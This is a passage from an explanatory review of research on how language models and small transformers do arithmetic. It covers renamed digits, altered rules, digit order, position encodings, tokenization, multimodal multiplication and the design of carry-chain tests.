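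Yan and colleagues also added written rules and worked examples to the prompt for ordinary digits, which made Qwen2.5-7B worse. Another model graded the working and judged Qwen2.5-7B's carrying correct 74% of the time without the rules and 38% to 55% with them, depending on the version. They infer that models rely on familiar patterns more than on stated rules. But Llama 3.2 11B did slightly better with one version of the rules than with none, and Qwen2.5-7B kept nearly all its accuracy when it first had to explain addition in its own words.

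### Misleading words

*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) replaced digits with strings of letters or with ordinary words. In one problem, "what" stands for 3, "is" for 4, "the" for 8, "capital" for 2, "of" for 5 and "France" for the plus sign. The question "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" means 34825 + 6071 =, and the correct answer is 40896. They used five sums of three- to five-digit numbers and gave each to four models ten times at every level of difficulty.

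When meaningless strings of letters stood for the digits, the models got 94% to 100% of the sums right. GPT-4o scored 94% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 100%, compared with 10% and 16% on the letter problems of Yan and colleagues. The sums were shorter than in those problems, and spaces separated the symbols. The prompt also listed the digit for each symbol, and an answer in ordinary digits counted as correct. A model could therefore translate the problem, add in base 10 and leave the answer in digits. Wu and colleagues had warned that superficial changes allow this shortcut. The high scores show that models can translate and add, but not that they can add directly in an unfamiliar notation.

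Accuracy fell when the symbols formed a question with a one-word answer. GPT-4o dropped to 40%, DeepSeek-V3 to 88% and o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, to 94%. The number of symbols to translate was the same as before, so the meaning of the words must have interfered. Most of the errors were failed attempts at the sum, but o1 sometimes answered the question instead.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 need checking because its percentages of correct answers are identical to GPT-4o's at every level above the easiest, which could be a copying error. The other percentages are also less precise than you would expect from 50 replies per level, because there were only five different sums.

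### Altered rules

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) takes short calculations from GSM8K and changes the rules of arithmetic in one of nine ways, such as swapping the meanings of + and ×, adding a constant to the result or reversing the digits. Under the reversal rule, 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 01 = 322, and the answer is 223. The random seed also sets details such as which constant is added.

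The model either receives the rule or has to infer it from up to 512 solved examples. Most models did better with the rule and no examples than with 512 examples and no rule:

| Model | Rule stated, no examples | 512 examples, no rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.7% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 87.7% |

GPT-5, the newest of these models, is the exception. All the scores include some lucky correct answers. A model that ignored the changes and always gave the ordinary answer would score about 20%, because some changes don't affect the result. For instance, 2 + 2 is still 4 after + and × swap meanings.

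Qwen2.5 72B scored 85.3% on reversed digits when the prompt included both the rule and examples, and 24.9% when it included only examples. The model could apply this rule but rarely inferred it from examples. Converting the result to another base was hard with or without the rule (43.6% and 36.0%), which agrees with the finding of Wu and colleagues.

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has found a rule that fits the examples. After one or two examples, many rules fit equally well, as with "plus" and "quus". O'Brien and colleagues therefore turned each model's explanation into a small program and ran it on the examples. When they counted answers as correct if they were based on any rule that fitted all the examples, GPT-5's accuracy after one example rose by 59 points. With 16 or more examples, this made almost no difference.

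They also tested whether the difficulty was learning a new notation or overriding an old one. One version swapped the usual signs, so that + meant ×, for example. The other replaced them with arbitrary capital letters, so that 5 + 4 might appear as 5 A 4. After eight examples, Qwen2.5 72B scored 96.4% with the letters but only about 29% with the swapped signs. The model had to work out what each symbol meant in both versions, so the signs' old meanings must account for most of the difference.

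Yan and colleagues similarly found that Qwen2.5-7B solved 1.3% of sums of up to three digits when other digits replaced the original ones, compared with 55% when letters replaced them. Digits are the more familiar tokens, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the lower score.

### A missing procedure or extra work?

The main objection to these tests is that a new notation makes addition harder even for a model that knows the procedure. In the letter problems of Yan and colleagues, every column requires at least one look-up in a list of 55 sums. Errors accumulate over many columns, as they do in multi-step multiplication, so a model that follows the right procedure but makes occasional errors may still have a low average score over all lengths. The letter scores did fall fairly steadily with length, as we would expect if errors accumulated this way.

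Using another base can also add steps. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) shows a model adding 66 and 50 in base 7 by converting them to 48 and 35 in base 10, adding those to get 83, and converting the result back to 146. Wu and colleagues discuss similar extra steps in a music task, where a model might recall a tune in its usual key and then transpose it. They argue that needing the extra steps may itself be a sign that the model depends on the familiar version. This is fair, but a model that converts between bases correctly is following a procedure, so the conversion is not evidence of recitation.

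Testing translation separately would help measure how much work the new symbols add. Suppose a model reads the new symbols correctly with probability *r*, adds correctly with probability *a* and writes the answer correctly in the new symbols with probability *w*. If the errors are independent, the model should solve a fraction *r* × *a* × *w* of the problems, and a much lower score would need another explanation.

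*1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this design. It rewrote 336 calculations in the numerals of 20 other scripts, such as Devanagari, which Hindi uses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly converted 92% of numbers into ordinary digits, and GPT-4o 89%, but the average accuracy of the four large models tested fell by roughly 66% to 87% on the calculations. Misreading the numbers can explain little of this drop. However, the models apparently also had to write their answers in the rare script, and the study did not test whether they could convert ordinary digits into it.

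Reddy and colleagues also estimated how much of the loss came from how rare numerals are split into tokens. Each additional token per digit lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 18%, while switching to Devanagari lowered them by about 86%, so tokenization was a minor part of the problem. The most helpful prompt change they tried was adding a list that matched the rare digits to ordinary ones.

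Practice should make the look-ups easier, so it offers another way to separate the two explanations. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B further on letter problems. It then solved 97% of sums of up to three digits, 69% at four to six, 23% at seven to nine and almost none beyond that. The letters were evidently no obstacle in short sums, but the model had not learned to add reliably at every length. It also lost the ability to add ordinary numbers. The gain from training is hard to measure because the paper's tables give two different starting scores for sums of up to three digits, 29% and 55%.

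Small transformers can learn methods that do not depend on fixed symbols if the symbols change meaning throughout training. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of equations from finite groups, such as addition on a clock face. The symbols took on new meanings in each sequence, so the model had to infer each symbol's role from the other equations. It reached near-perfect accuracy, even on groups that were not in its training data. However, these problems did not involve columns or carries.

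Written working also reduces the burden, because the model can look up one column at a time. Yan and colleagues' letter prompt asked for written working, but models trained to reason at length made better use of it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 27% on letters, against 4% for Llama 3.3 70B, though it was slightly worse on digits. This supports the view that the burden causes part of the failure, but the training may also have improved the model's procedure.

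A model may also have the mechanism it needs to solve a problem but fail to use it. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that the same small set of neurons handles arithmetic in ordinary notation, word problems and computer code. When a model failed in one format, setting these neurons to their activity from another format corrected most of the errors. It is an open question whether this also holds for renamed digits.

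| Study | Translation tested separately | Practice with the new notation or rules | Written working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | No, only the next number | Up to 16 worked examples | With and without |
| Yan and colleagues | None described | Two worked examples, further training | Yes |
| De Leeuw and colleagues | No | No | Built into o1 and R1 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | No | Up to 512 examples, further training | Yes |
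| Reddy and colleagues | Into ordinary digits only | No | No |

None of these studies combined all three controls on the same problems.

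## How do digit order, markers and tokenization change the result?

Even with ordinary digits and base 10, there are many ways to write a sum, and the choice can decide whether a small transformer learns to add long numbers. Here is 653 + 49 = 702 in the formats that researchers have compared:

| Format | The sum | What it makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 653+49=702 | Nothing |
| Zero-padded | 653+049=0702 | Lining up digits, and knowing how long the answer is |
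| Answer reversed | 653+49=207 | Carrying, because the units come first |
| All numbers reversed | 356+94=207 | Carrying, and counting columns from the start of each number |
| Index hints | a0b6c5d3+a0b0c4d9=a0b7c0d2 | Finding the digits of a column, which share a letter |
| Index hints, reversed | a3b5c6d0+a9b4c0d0=a2b0c7d0 | Finding the digits and carrying |
| Random spaces | 6 53+4 9=70 2 | Ignoring fixed positions, which are no longer a useful clue |
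| Separators | 6 5 3 + 4 9 = 7 0 2 | Preparing each digit, because there is an extra step before it |

In the plain format, the model has to write the 7 first, although the 7 depends on a carry that starts in the units. In the reversed format, the model writes 2, then 0, then 7, and each digit depends only on the two digits in its column and one carry. The carry doesn't appear in the text, but the model can work it out from the column before. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) explains this with the same sum. In the tens column, 5 + 4 makes 9, so if the model has written 0, the total must have been 10, with a 1 to carry.

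Reversing the answer does not help the model find the two digits it has to add. The 5 in 653 is the second digit of its number, while the 4 in 49 is the first. Zero-padding puts them in the same place, but the model still has to count to that place, which is hard in a 60-digit number. Index hints, which Hattie Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, remove the need to count. After writing the letter c in the answer, the model can find the digits that follow the two earlier c's, 5 and 4.

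### Training to 40 digits and testing at 100

How much a format helps depends on the model's position encoding. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) compared many combinations of format and position encoding in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*. They trained a transformer with 25 million parameters on 30 million sums of 1 to 40 digits and tested it on 1,000 sums of each length. The two numbers in a sum always had the same length.

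The best combination used reversed numbers, index hints and a position encoding called FIRE. In the best of ten runs, the model got more than 98% of 100-digit sums exactly right, for an extrapolation ratio of 2.5. Zhou and colleagues list ratios of 1.0, 1.1, 1.125 and 1.5 for four earlier studies.

FIRE adjusts how strongly the token at position i attends to an earlier token at position j by adding this term to the attention score:

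b(i, j) = f( ψ(i − j) / ψ(max(L, i)) ), where ψ(x) = log(cx + 1)

Here f is a small neural network, and c and L are numbers that the model learns. The distance i − j is never greater than i, so the fraction lies between 0 and 1. A longer sum therefore does not give f inputs far outside the range used in training. The best combination also randomised the positions, drawing position numbers during training from a range larger than the test would need.

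Zhou and colleagues then changed one part at a time, usually reporting the best of five or ten runs. They compared FIRE with RoPE, which rotates a token's internal representation by an angle that depends on its position, with KerpleLog, which weakens attention as distance grows, and with no position encoding at all. (A transformer that reads from left to right can pick up some information about order without one.)

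| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| RoPE, KerpleLog or no encoding instead of FIRE | Accuracy falls visibly beyond 60 digits |
| No index hints | All four fail beyond 40 digits, and FIRE and no encoding do poorly even at 40 |
| Ordinary digit order | Worse with all four; with FIRE, accuracy declines beyond 60 digits |
| Random spaces | A slight gain for RoPE and KerpleLog, a marked loss for FIRE and no encoding |
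| Randomised positions | A large gain for FIRE, a large loss for KerpleLog |
| 268 million parameters instead of 25 million | Worse with FIRE and no encoding, better with RoPE and KerpleLog |
| Training on up to 30, 20 or 10 digits | With FIRE, the model reaches only 45, 25 or 10 digits |

The models seem to have struggled mainly with finding the right digits. Those trained on 10-digit sums without hints often summed digits next to the correct ones when given 11-digit sums. When the question placed matching digits side by side, the model instead put results in the wrong place in the answer. With hints, errors were about as common in columns with a carry as in columns without one.

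The index hints also limit the length of the sums the model can handle. Each training example used consecutive hints from a list of 102 symbols, starting at a random point. A 100-digit sum needs 101 hints, including one for a final carry. The model had therefore seen practically every symbol it needed during training, though never so many in one sum. This is real extrapolation in length, but the researchers had to choose the maximum length before training.

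### Lucky and unlucky runs

The 98% figure comes from the best of ten runs, and the others were often much worse. The ten FIRE models trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) later reported that all ten learned sums of up to 40 digits perfectly, but that accuracy on longer sums varied from nearly perfect at 100 digits to 0% at 90.

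Zhou and colleagues also combined three sets of initial weights with five data orders. Both affected the results, although some initial weights did well with every data order. Accuracy on long sums rose and fell during training. Stronger regularisation, a standard way to make training more stable, helped only a little.

All the runs look equally good up to 40 digits, so researchers have to test longer sums to find out which ones will handle 100. A best-of-ten figure shows that the design can learn to add long numbers, but not that it usually does. If only one run in five succeeded, the best of ten would still succeed about 89% of the time.

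Ten runs are too few to show how outcomes are distributed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models of various sizes from hundreds of random seeds on reversed sums with index hints. The training sums had up to 35 digits, and the test sums 40. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded at 40 digits and one that mostly failed. The groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error, so strict scoring did not create them.

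As the models got larger, the share of runs that solved more than 20% of the test sums rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained only one model of each size could easily have mistaken this change in the odds of success for addition appearing at a certain size. Models with a single layer, however, never succeeded at 40 digits, even when they were perfect on shorter sums.

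*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports similar instability in a different set-up. Its models were trained on reversed addition with up to 16 digits and on two simpler, related tasks with up to 32. The ability to handle longer inputs carried over to addition in only some runs. The five runs in each group used the same data, so the difference came from the initial weights. With such split outcomes, an average accuracy of 50% may not describe any actual run, and reporting how many runs succeeded is more useful.

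### Putting the columns into the position encoding

Index hints double the length of the text, which Cho and colleagues estimate can quadruple training time and memory. The model also has to write the hints in its answer along with the digits. In 2024, two teams independently found ways to give the model the same information through the position encoding.

Cho and colleagues' method, position coupling, gives all the digits in a column the same position number. They pad the numbers with zeros and reverse only the answer:

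| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The tens digits 5 and 4 both have position 7, and so does the tens digit of the answer. The starting number, 6 in this example, is random during training, so training covers all the positions the model will need later. After training on sums of up to 30 digits, one-layer models had a median accuracy above 95% at 200 digits, the maximum their position numbers allowed. Models trained on only 10 digits reached 70 digits, whereas Zhou and colleagues' models had not got beyond 10.

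These are medians over eight runs, so they are much stronger evidence than the best of ten runs. But when Cho and colleagues compared training lengths, they used error on 200-digit sums to choose which saved version of each model to test. Long sums therefore influenced the choice of version, even though they were not in the training data.

They also trained models with index hints on sums of up to 30 digits, and these models did not get past 50 digits. This does not contradict the earlier result, because they had to work without the original code, did not use FIRE, and reported medians instead of the best run.

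The best format also depended on the size of the network. One-layer models needed zero-padding and reversal to generalise almost perfectly. Six-layer models did slightly better without these aids than with them. Without the aids, they also did better than one-layer models. Cho and colleagues suggest that a larger network may find a shortcut that works only at the training lengths.

A one-layer model needs some information about position. Cho and colleagues prove that without it, the model gives the same answer to any two questions that contain the same digits in a different order, such as 653+49 and 563+49, so it could solve at most 6.2% of three-digit sums and 0.13% of five-digit sums. With coupled positions, a one-layer transformer can in principle add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of its internal representations.

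McLeish and colleagues' version, Abacus embeddings, numbers the digits of each number from its start. They reverse all the numbers, so the units digit always comes first and digits in the same column get the same position. In 356+94=207, which is 653+49=702 with each number reversed, the 5, 4 and 0 are all in position 2 without padding. In ordinary order the method would pair the wrong digits, because the 6 in 653 and the 4 in 49 would both be in position 1.

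The models, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, got up to 99% of 100-digit sums right, averaged over three runs, and continued to work at 120 digits. During training, the numbering of digit positions began at a random point between 1 and 100, so training covered positions up to about 120. The tests included pairs of different lengths, which many earlier studies had left out. Accuracy on sums longer than those in training rose from 92.9% to 99.1% when the network both received the input again at every layer and reused the same layers several times. In multiplication, the models were almost perfect on numbers of up to 15 digits, the longest in training.

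### Written steps and separators

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, object that the earlier formats are "tailored" to addition. They wanted a format that would work for any algorithm, so they had the model write out its working as a series of slightly altered copies. The idea comes from the Turing machine, a theoretical computer that changes one symbol on a tape at a time. In their notation, the example becomes:

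`653+49 | 65d+4j(1,2) | 6f+e(1,02) | g+^(0,702) | 702`

The letters a to j stand for 0 to 9 and mark the column the model is working on. The brackets hold the carry and the answer so far, and ^ shows that a number has run out of digits. In the first step, 3 + 9 = 12 gives a carry of 1 and an answer digit of 2. Each step then drops the finished column.

With a position encoding designed for copying, a model trained on numbers of up to 50 digits got 98% of 100-digit sums right. It also got 97% right when multiplying a 100-digit number by a one-digit or three-digit number. Results still varied between seeds, though less than in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

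| Method | Longest training sums | Longest reported success | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 40 digits | 100 digits | 2.5 | Over 98%, best of 10 runs |
| Cho and colleagues | 30 digits | 200 digits | 6.7 | Over 95%, median of 8 runs |
| McLeish and colleagues | 20 digits | 120 digits | 6 | Up to 99% at 100 digits, mean of 3 runs |
| Hou and colleagues | 50 digits | 100 digits | 2 | 98%, with written working |

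A format can also help without giving the model any information about the columns. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a small transformer on a million products of two four-digit numbers, without intermediate steps. One version put a space between neighbouring digits, so 653 × 49 = 31997 became 0 6 5 3 * 0 0 4 9 = 0 0 0 3 1 9 9 7. With the spaces, the model solved 89% of new problems, and two more runs reached 80% and 78%. Without them, it solved 1%, because it never learned the middle digits of the answer.

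Their explanation is that a transformer predicts each token from the position just before it. Without spaces, the position that holds one digit must also be used to predict the next, while the position that holds a space is needed only for that prediction. But spaces also give the network nearly twice as many positions at which to compute, and the experiment did not separate the two effects. Satariyan and colleagues suggest separating them by putting spaces only in the question or only in the answer. They also trained just one model without spaces, although a bad random seed is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 80 points. Bai and colleagues had reported less than 1% accuracy on products of this size after ordinary training, which may also be partly due to the format.

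### Grouping digits for finished models

Outside researchers cannot retrain GPT-4 with a different tokenizer, but they can change how its existing one splits numbers. GPT-3 had tokens for strings that were common in text, so 710 might be a single token while 711 was not. Most later models split numbers more regularly. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, report that PaLM, Mistral and the first two versions of Llama use one token per digit, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers into groups of three digits from the left. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) adds Qwen to the single-digit group, and lists newer versions of Llama and OpenAI's recent open models among those with tokens of up to three digits.

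Larger tokens mean fewer steps, but more work in each. As Baeumel and colleagues point out, Llama 3 has to produce all the digits of a three-digit answer at once. Grouping from the left causes a further problem, which *IGC* (2025) describes for Llama 3.1 8B: the place value of a digit depends on how long the number is. Singh and Strouse show what this does to a sum:

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Answer |
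|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 830 208 0 | 352 945 6 | 118 315 36 |
| From the right | 8 302 080 | 3 529 456 | 11 831 536 |

When digits are grouped from the left, the 208 in the first number covers the thousands to the tens places, but the 315 in the answer covers the ten-thousands to the hundreds. The groups cover different places because the answer has one more digit than the numbers being added.

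A tester can make the tokenizer group digits from the right by adding commas, as in 8,302,080. Singh and Strouse tried this on 90 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in the prompt. With the March 2023 versions of the models, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

Familiarity with commas did not explain the gain. Reddy and colleagues counted six number formats in large text collections, and the one with commas between groups of three and a decimal point made up 63% of the total. But spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in Singh and Strouse's test. The extra tokens did not explain the gain either, since separators that kept the grouping from the left often made the results worse.

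GPT-3.5's errors confirm that the grouping was the problem. When the answer was as long as one of the numbers being added, accuracy was similar with both groupings. When the answer was longer than both, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of sums right with grouping from the left. Apart from a few invalid replies, its wrong answers to these sums always had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference.

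This type of failure accounts for most of the low score. If you pick seven- to nine-digit numbers as Singh and Strouse did, the answer is longer than both numbers in about 23% of sums. GPT-3.5 got 94% of the other sums right, so its overall accuracy should have been about 74%, close to the 75.6% in the main test.

GPT-3.5 could also fix the problem itself. When the prompt's examples showed it how to repeat the sum with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the original sum included them. Writing only the answer with commas helped less. The effect was smaller in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-5's tokenizer still groups digits from the left, and its results follow a pattern that repeats every three digits.

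These tests cannot show which tokenization is best for training. Researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on the same text with different tokenizations, which Singh and Strouse call the "gold experiment". This is expensive, and it isn't obvious what to hold constant, because a model with three-digit tokens is trained on more numbers for the same token count. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens consistently did better.

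### The same product in text, images and speech

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, varied the format much more widely. They generated 10,000 multiplication problems and presented each one as numerals, as number words, as a picture of either, and, for models that accept sound, as speech. They measured difficulty by a quantity called arithmetic load:

C = (total digits in both numbers) × (non-zero digits in both numbers)

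For 47 × 36, C is 4 × 4 = 16. For 47 × 60, it is 4 × 3 = 12, because multiplying by zero is easy. If two numbers have d digits each and no zeros, C is 4d², or four times the number of digit products in long multiplication. That gives 36 for three-digit numbers, 64 for four-digit and 100 for five-digit.

For each model and format, Balter and colleagues fitted a curve that gives the probability of a correct answer at each value of C. The table shows the load at which this probability falls to 50%:

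| Model | Numerals | Number words | Picture of numerals | Picture of words | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 52.9 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.4 | 52.6 | 52.9 | 52.6 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51.3 | 49.7 | 49.8 | 49.6 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.2 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 74.3 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 66.9 | 60.6 | – |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.9 | 65.3 | 61.9 | 50.8 | – |

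(The speech result for GPT-4o comes from a separate audio version.)

Accuracy fell steeply around these values. The curve for GPT-5.4 with numerals predicts over 99% accuracy for products of two three-digit numbers, 68% for four-digit numbers and less than 1% for five-digit numbers. The format made little difference for the first four models in the table. GPT-5.4 did worse with pictures of words, and Grok 4.20 did worse with every format other than numerals.

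In separate perception checks, the models read the numbers with more than 99% accuracy in every format, so Balter and colleagues conclude that the losses came mainly from the calculation. This is plausible, but reading a number on its own is easier than reading it and then multiplying it, so Grok 4.20 may still have lost track of some digits when multiplying. Reddy and colleagues found a similar gap between converting rare numerals and calculating with them.

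Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is not in the table, made no mistakes up to a load of 100 in any format. In further trials, it began to fail only at about 360, the load of a problem such as 1632178320 × 5683473970. It produced at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models and took over an hour per format, while the others took minutes. The other models may therefore have failed at lower loads because they did less working, and not only because they were less capable.

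Arithmetic load is a convenient but rough measure. If there are no zeros, multiplying a seven-digit number by a one-digit number has a load of 64, the same as multiplying two four-digit numbers, but it needs only 7 single-digit multiplications instead of 16. The measure also ignores carries. Even so, it explained more than half of the variation in correct answers for most models and formats.

### Can a format help too much, or too little?

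A critic could say that index hints and coupled positions solve part of the task for the model. To add 653 and 49 in ordinary notation, a model has to work out that the 5 lines up with the 4. Zhou and colleagues see this step as the main obstacle to adding longer numbers, and coupled positions remove it. Cho and colleagues describe their aim as giving the model the known structure of the task. Turing programs provide even more help, since their training examples spell out every column sum and carry.

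The defence of helping models align digits is that people get similar help when they write numbers in columns before adding, as McLeish and colleagues point out. A transformer receives a single row of tokens, so a model that fails in the plain format may have trouble with counting positions rather than with carrying.

Cho and colleagues' 200-digit result is good evidence that a transformer can learn a carrying rule from short sums and apply it to much longer ones when the columns are marked. It does not show that a transformer can learn addition from numbers as people normally write them. To test that while keeping the benefits of a better format, researchers could give the model a plain sum and have it add the index hints itself before solving the sum. GPT-3.5 did something similar when it repeated a problem with commas.

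An unhelpful format can also lead testers to underestimate a model. Someone who tested GPT-3.5 only on numbers without commas might have concluded that it couldn't carry into a new column, although it could carry almost every time with commas. The score without commas is still the right one for predicting how the model will do when users omit commas.

A failure is more informative when it persists across formats. Qwen3-VL-235B reached its limit at almost the same load with numerals, words and pictures, so the format is unlikely to have caused the limit. But reporting only the best score from many formats inflates the result, as reporting the best of ten runs would, because some formats will do well by luck. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the format on one set of generated problems and reporting the score on another.

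## Which test lengths and carry patterns are informative?

After choosing a format, researchers must decide how long the test sums should be and where the carries should fall. A model with a limited rule for carrying can get almost every random 100-digit sum right, while a model that carries properly but gets 1% of columns wrong will fail most of them.

### Choosing the lengths

The extrapolation ratio doesn't show how many extra columns a model had to handle. The best run of Zhou and colleagues went from 40 digits in training to 100 in testing, a ratio of 2.5. A model that trained on 4 digits and succeeded at 10 would have the same ratio, but it would have handled only six extra columns instead of 60.

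Failure just beyond the training length can be informative. For example, models trained on 10-digit sums added the wrong digits together at 11 digits. Success at 11 digits, however, gives little reason to expect success at 20, so it helps to report accuracy at several lengths as well as the ratio.

The way a program draws numbers also determines which lengths a test covers. If it picks uniformly from all whole numbers below 10^d, 90% of them will have d digits, 9% will have d − 1, and only 1% will be shorter. In a test of numbers "up to 40 digits", about one number in 10²⁰ would have 20 digits or fewer. To cover all lengths evenly, the program has to pick the length first and then the digits. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, did this when they trained small transformers to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit. (This is not the team that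 trained models from hundreds of random seeds.)

One of their sorting experiments shows what can go wrong with uniform sampling. Early in training, a transformer learning to sort four random numbers below 10,000 was already perfect on items like its training examples. But it got less than 10% right when the four numbers had one, two, three and four digits, as in 15, 4, 5303, 920. Only about one in 57,000 random items has this mix of lengths, so 100,000 training examples, the usual number in their sorting experiments, would include about two. When four-digit numbers differed only in the last digit, the model ordered those digits correctly only about 70% of the time.

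The two numbers in a sum can have equal or unequal lengths. If a program picks each length independently from 1 to 40, then on average the longer number will have 27 digits, but only 14 columns will contain two digits to add. In the other columns, the model mostly copies digits. Equal lengths involve more adding, while unequal lengths test whether the model can line up the columns, so it helps to report the two kinds separately.

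Adding more than two numbers makes each column harder because the carry can be larger, up to 3 with four numbers, and the model has more terms to track. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding one to six amounts, such as more customers buying DVDs, to 50 templates based on GSM8K word problems. All ten open models became less accurate as the number of amounts grew. A common error was leaving out a term or counting it twice, which has little to do with carrying.

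### Rare carries

Random numbers seldom produce long carry chains. A carry starts in a column when the two digits add up to 10 or more, as 45 of the 100 digit pairs do. It passes through the next column if the digits there add up to exactly 9, as 10 pairs do. The probability that a carry starts in the units column of a ten-digit sum and crosses all nine other columns is therefore about 0.45 × 0.1⁹, or one in 2.2 billion. Shorter chains can start in several places, but they are rare too:

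| Columns that one carry crosses | Expected in 1,000 random ten-digit sums | Expected in a million |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 36 | 36,000 |
| At least 3 | 3 | 3,150 |
| At least 4 | 0.3 | 270 |
| At least 5 | 0.02 | 23 |
| All 9 | 0.0000005 | 0.0005 |

Longer numbers hardly help a test detect a model that looks at only a few columns to work out each carry. A model could use just the five columns to the right, guessing when each of them adds up to 9, and still get about 99.95% of random 100-digit sums right. In a test of 1,000 such sums, it would more likely than not make no mistakes.

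Constructed sums can expose a rule like this at ten digits:

`5555555555 + 4444444444 = 9999999999`

`5555555555 + 4444444445 = 10000000000`

The questions differ in one digit, and the answers have no digit in common. A program can make varied items of this kind by first choosing the column totals (10 or more where the chain starts, 9 along its length, 8 or less where it stops) and then picking digits that fit.

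Zhao and colleagues built three sets of unusual sums for transformers trained on random numbers below 1,000. They used only versions of the models that scored above 97% on ordinary random sums.

| Test set | Example | Two numbers | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard carry: every column produces the largest possible carry | 999 + 999 | 99.99% | 99.48% | 95.17% |
| Correlated: the numbers share their first two digits | 314 + 316 + 311 + 319 | 99.98% | 99.15% | 97.07% |
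| Edge case: the answer is within 2 of a multiple of 1,000 | 890 + 109 | 98.03% | 97.22% | 95.25% |

The models did well on all three sets, and some of the scores may be no lower than on random sums. The decline in the hard-carry row may also be due more to limited exposure in training than to carrying itself. Every column produces the largest possible carry in about 13% of random sums of two numbers, 0.6% of sums of three and 0.01% of sums of four, so the model that added four numbers had seen very few such sums in training.

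A hard carry also differs from a long carry chain. In 999 + 999, every column produces a carry of its own, so a model can ignore the columns further to the right. The edge cases come closer to testing chains. Two numbers below 1,000 add up to 999 only if every column adds up to 9, and in most sums that come to 1,000, a carry starts in the units and crosses the other two columns. The two-number model got almost 2% of the edge cases wrong, compared with 0.02% or less of the other two sets.

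Edge cases may have been harder because of the order in which these transformers learned the digits. They learned the highest digit of the answer first and the units last, even when they had to write the units first. Partway through training, their wrong answers were already close to the right total. They seem to have estimated the size of the answer before they learned to carry. Near a multiple of 1,000, a tiny error in that estimate can change every digit.

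*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) balances its sums of two, four and six digits by the number of carries. This ensures enough sums with few carries and enough with many, but it does not distinguish 999 + 999 from 555 + 445. Both have three carries, but only the second has a chain, because its tens and hundreds columns carry only when they receive a carry from the column to their right.

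Multiplication produces larger carries than addition does. In 99 × 99, the tens column adds up to 170 and passes on 17. *Close enough?* (2026) tested small Qwen3.5 models on products of up to three digits by four and reports that accuracy fell steadily as the amount of carrying rose, except at the largest problem size, which had too few carry-free problems for a comparison. Choosing the carries first when generating problems would avoid this gap.

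### Carries in other number bases

Longer numbers usually contain more carries, so it is hard to tell whether length or carrying makes a problem difficult. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) separated the two by changing the number base. Small transformers read a whole number n and had to write n/2 if it was even and 3n + 1 if it was odd.

Calculating 3n + 1 in base b starts at the rightmost digit with a carry of 1. For each digit d with incoming carry c, one writes (3d + c) mod b and carries ⌊(3d + c) / b⌋. In base 6, the incoming carry never affects the outgoing one. For example, the digit 5 gives 15, 16 or 17, and the outgoing carry is 2 in each case. In base 8, the same three totals give carries of 1, 2 and 2. The outgoing carry then depends on the incoming one, and a run of such digits forms a chain of dependent carries.

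The study measures this dependence with a number called η₁:

η₁ = max TV(P_c, P_c′)

Here P_c is the distribution of outgoing carries for a random digit with incoming carry c, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability under two distributions. The maximum is over all pairs of incoming carries. For 3n + 1, η₁ is 0 in bases divisible by 3 and 1/b in the other bases tested.

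Before training, Gomezjurado Gonzalez wrote down which bases should be easier if carries mattered and which if input length mattered. The results clearly favoured carries:

| Base | η₁ | Digits in 200,000, the largest input | Training numbers needed for 90% accuracy (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 7 | 417 and 402 |
| 12 | 0 | 5 | 1,764 and 1,638 |
| 24 | 0 | 4 | 2,047 and 2,003 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 5 | 5,115 and 5,812 |
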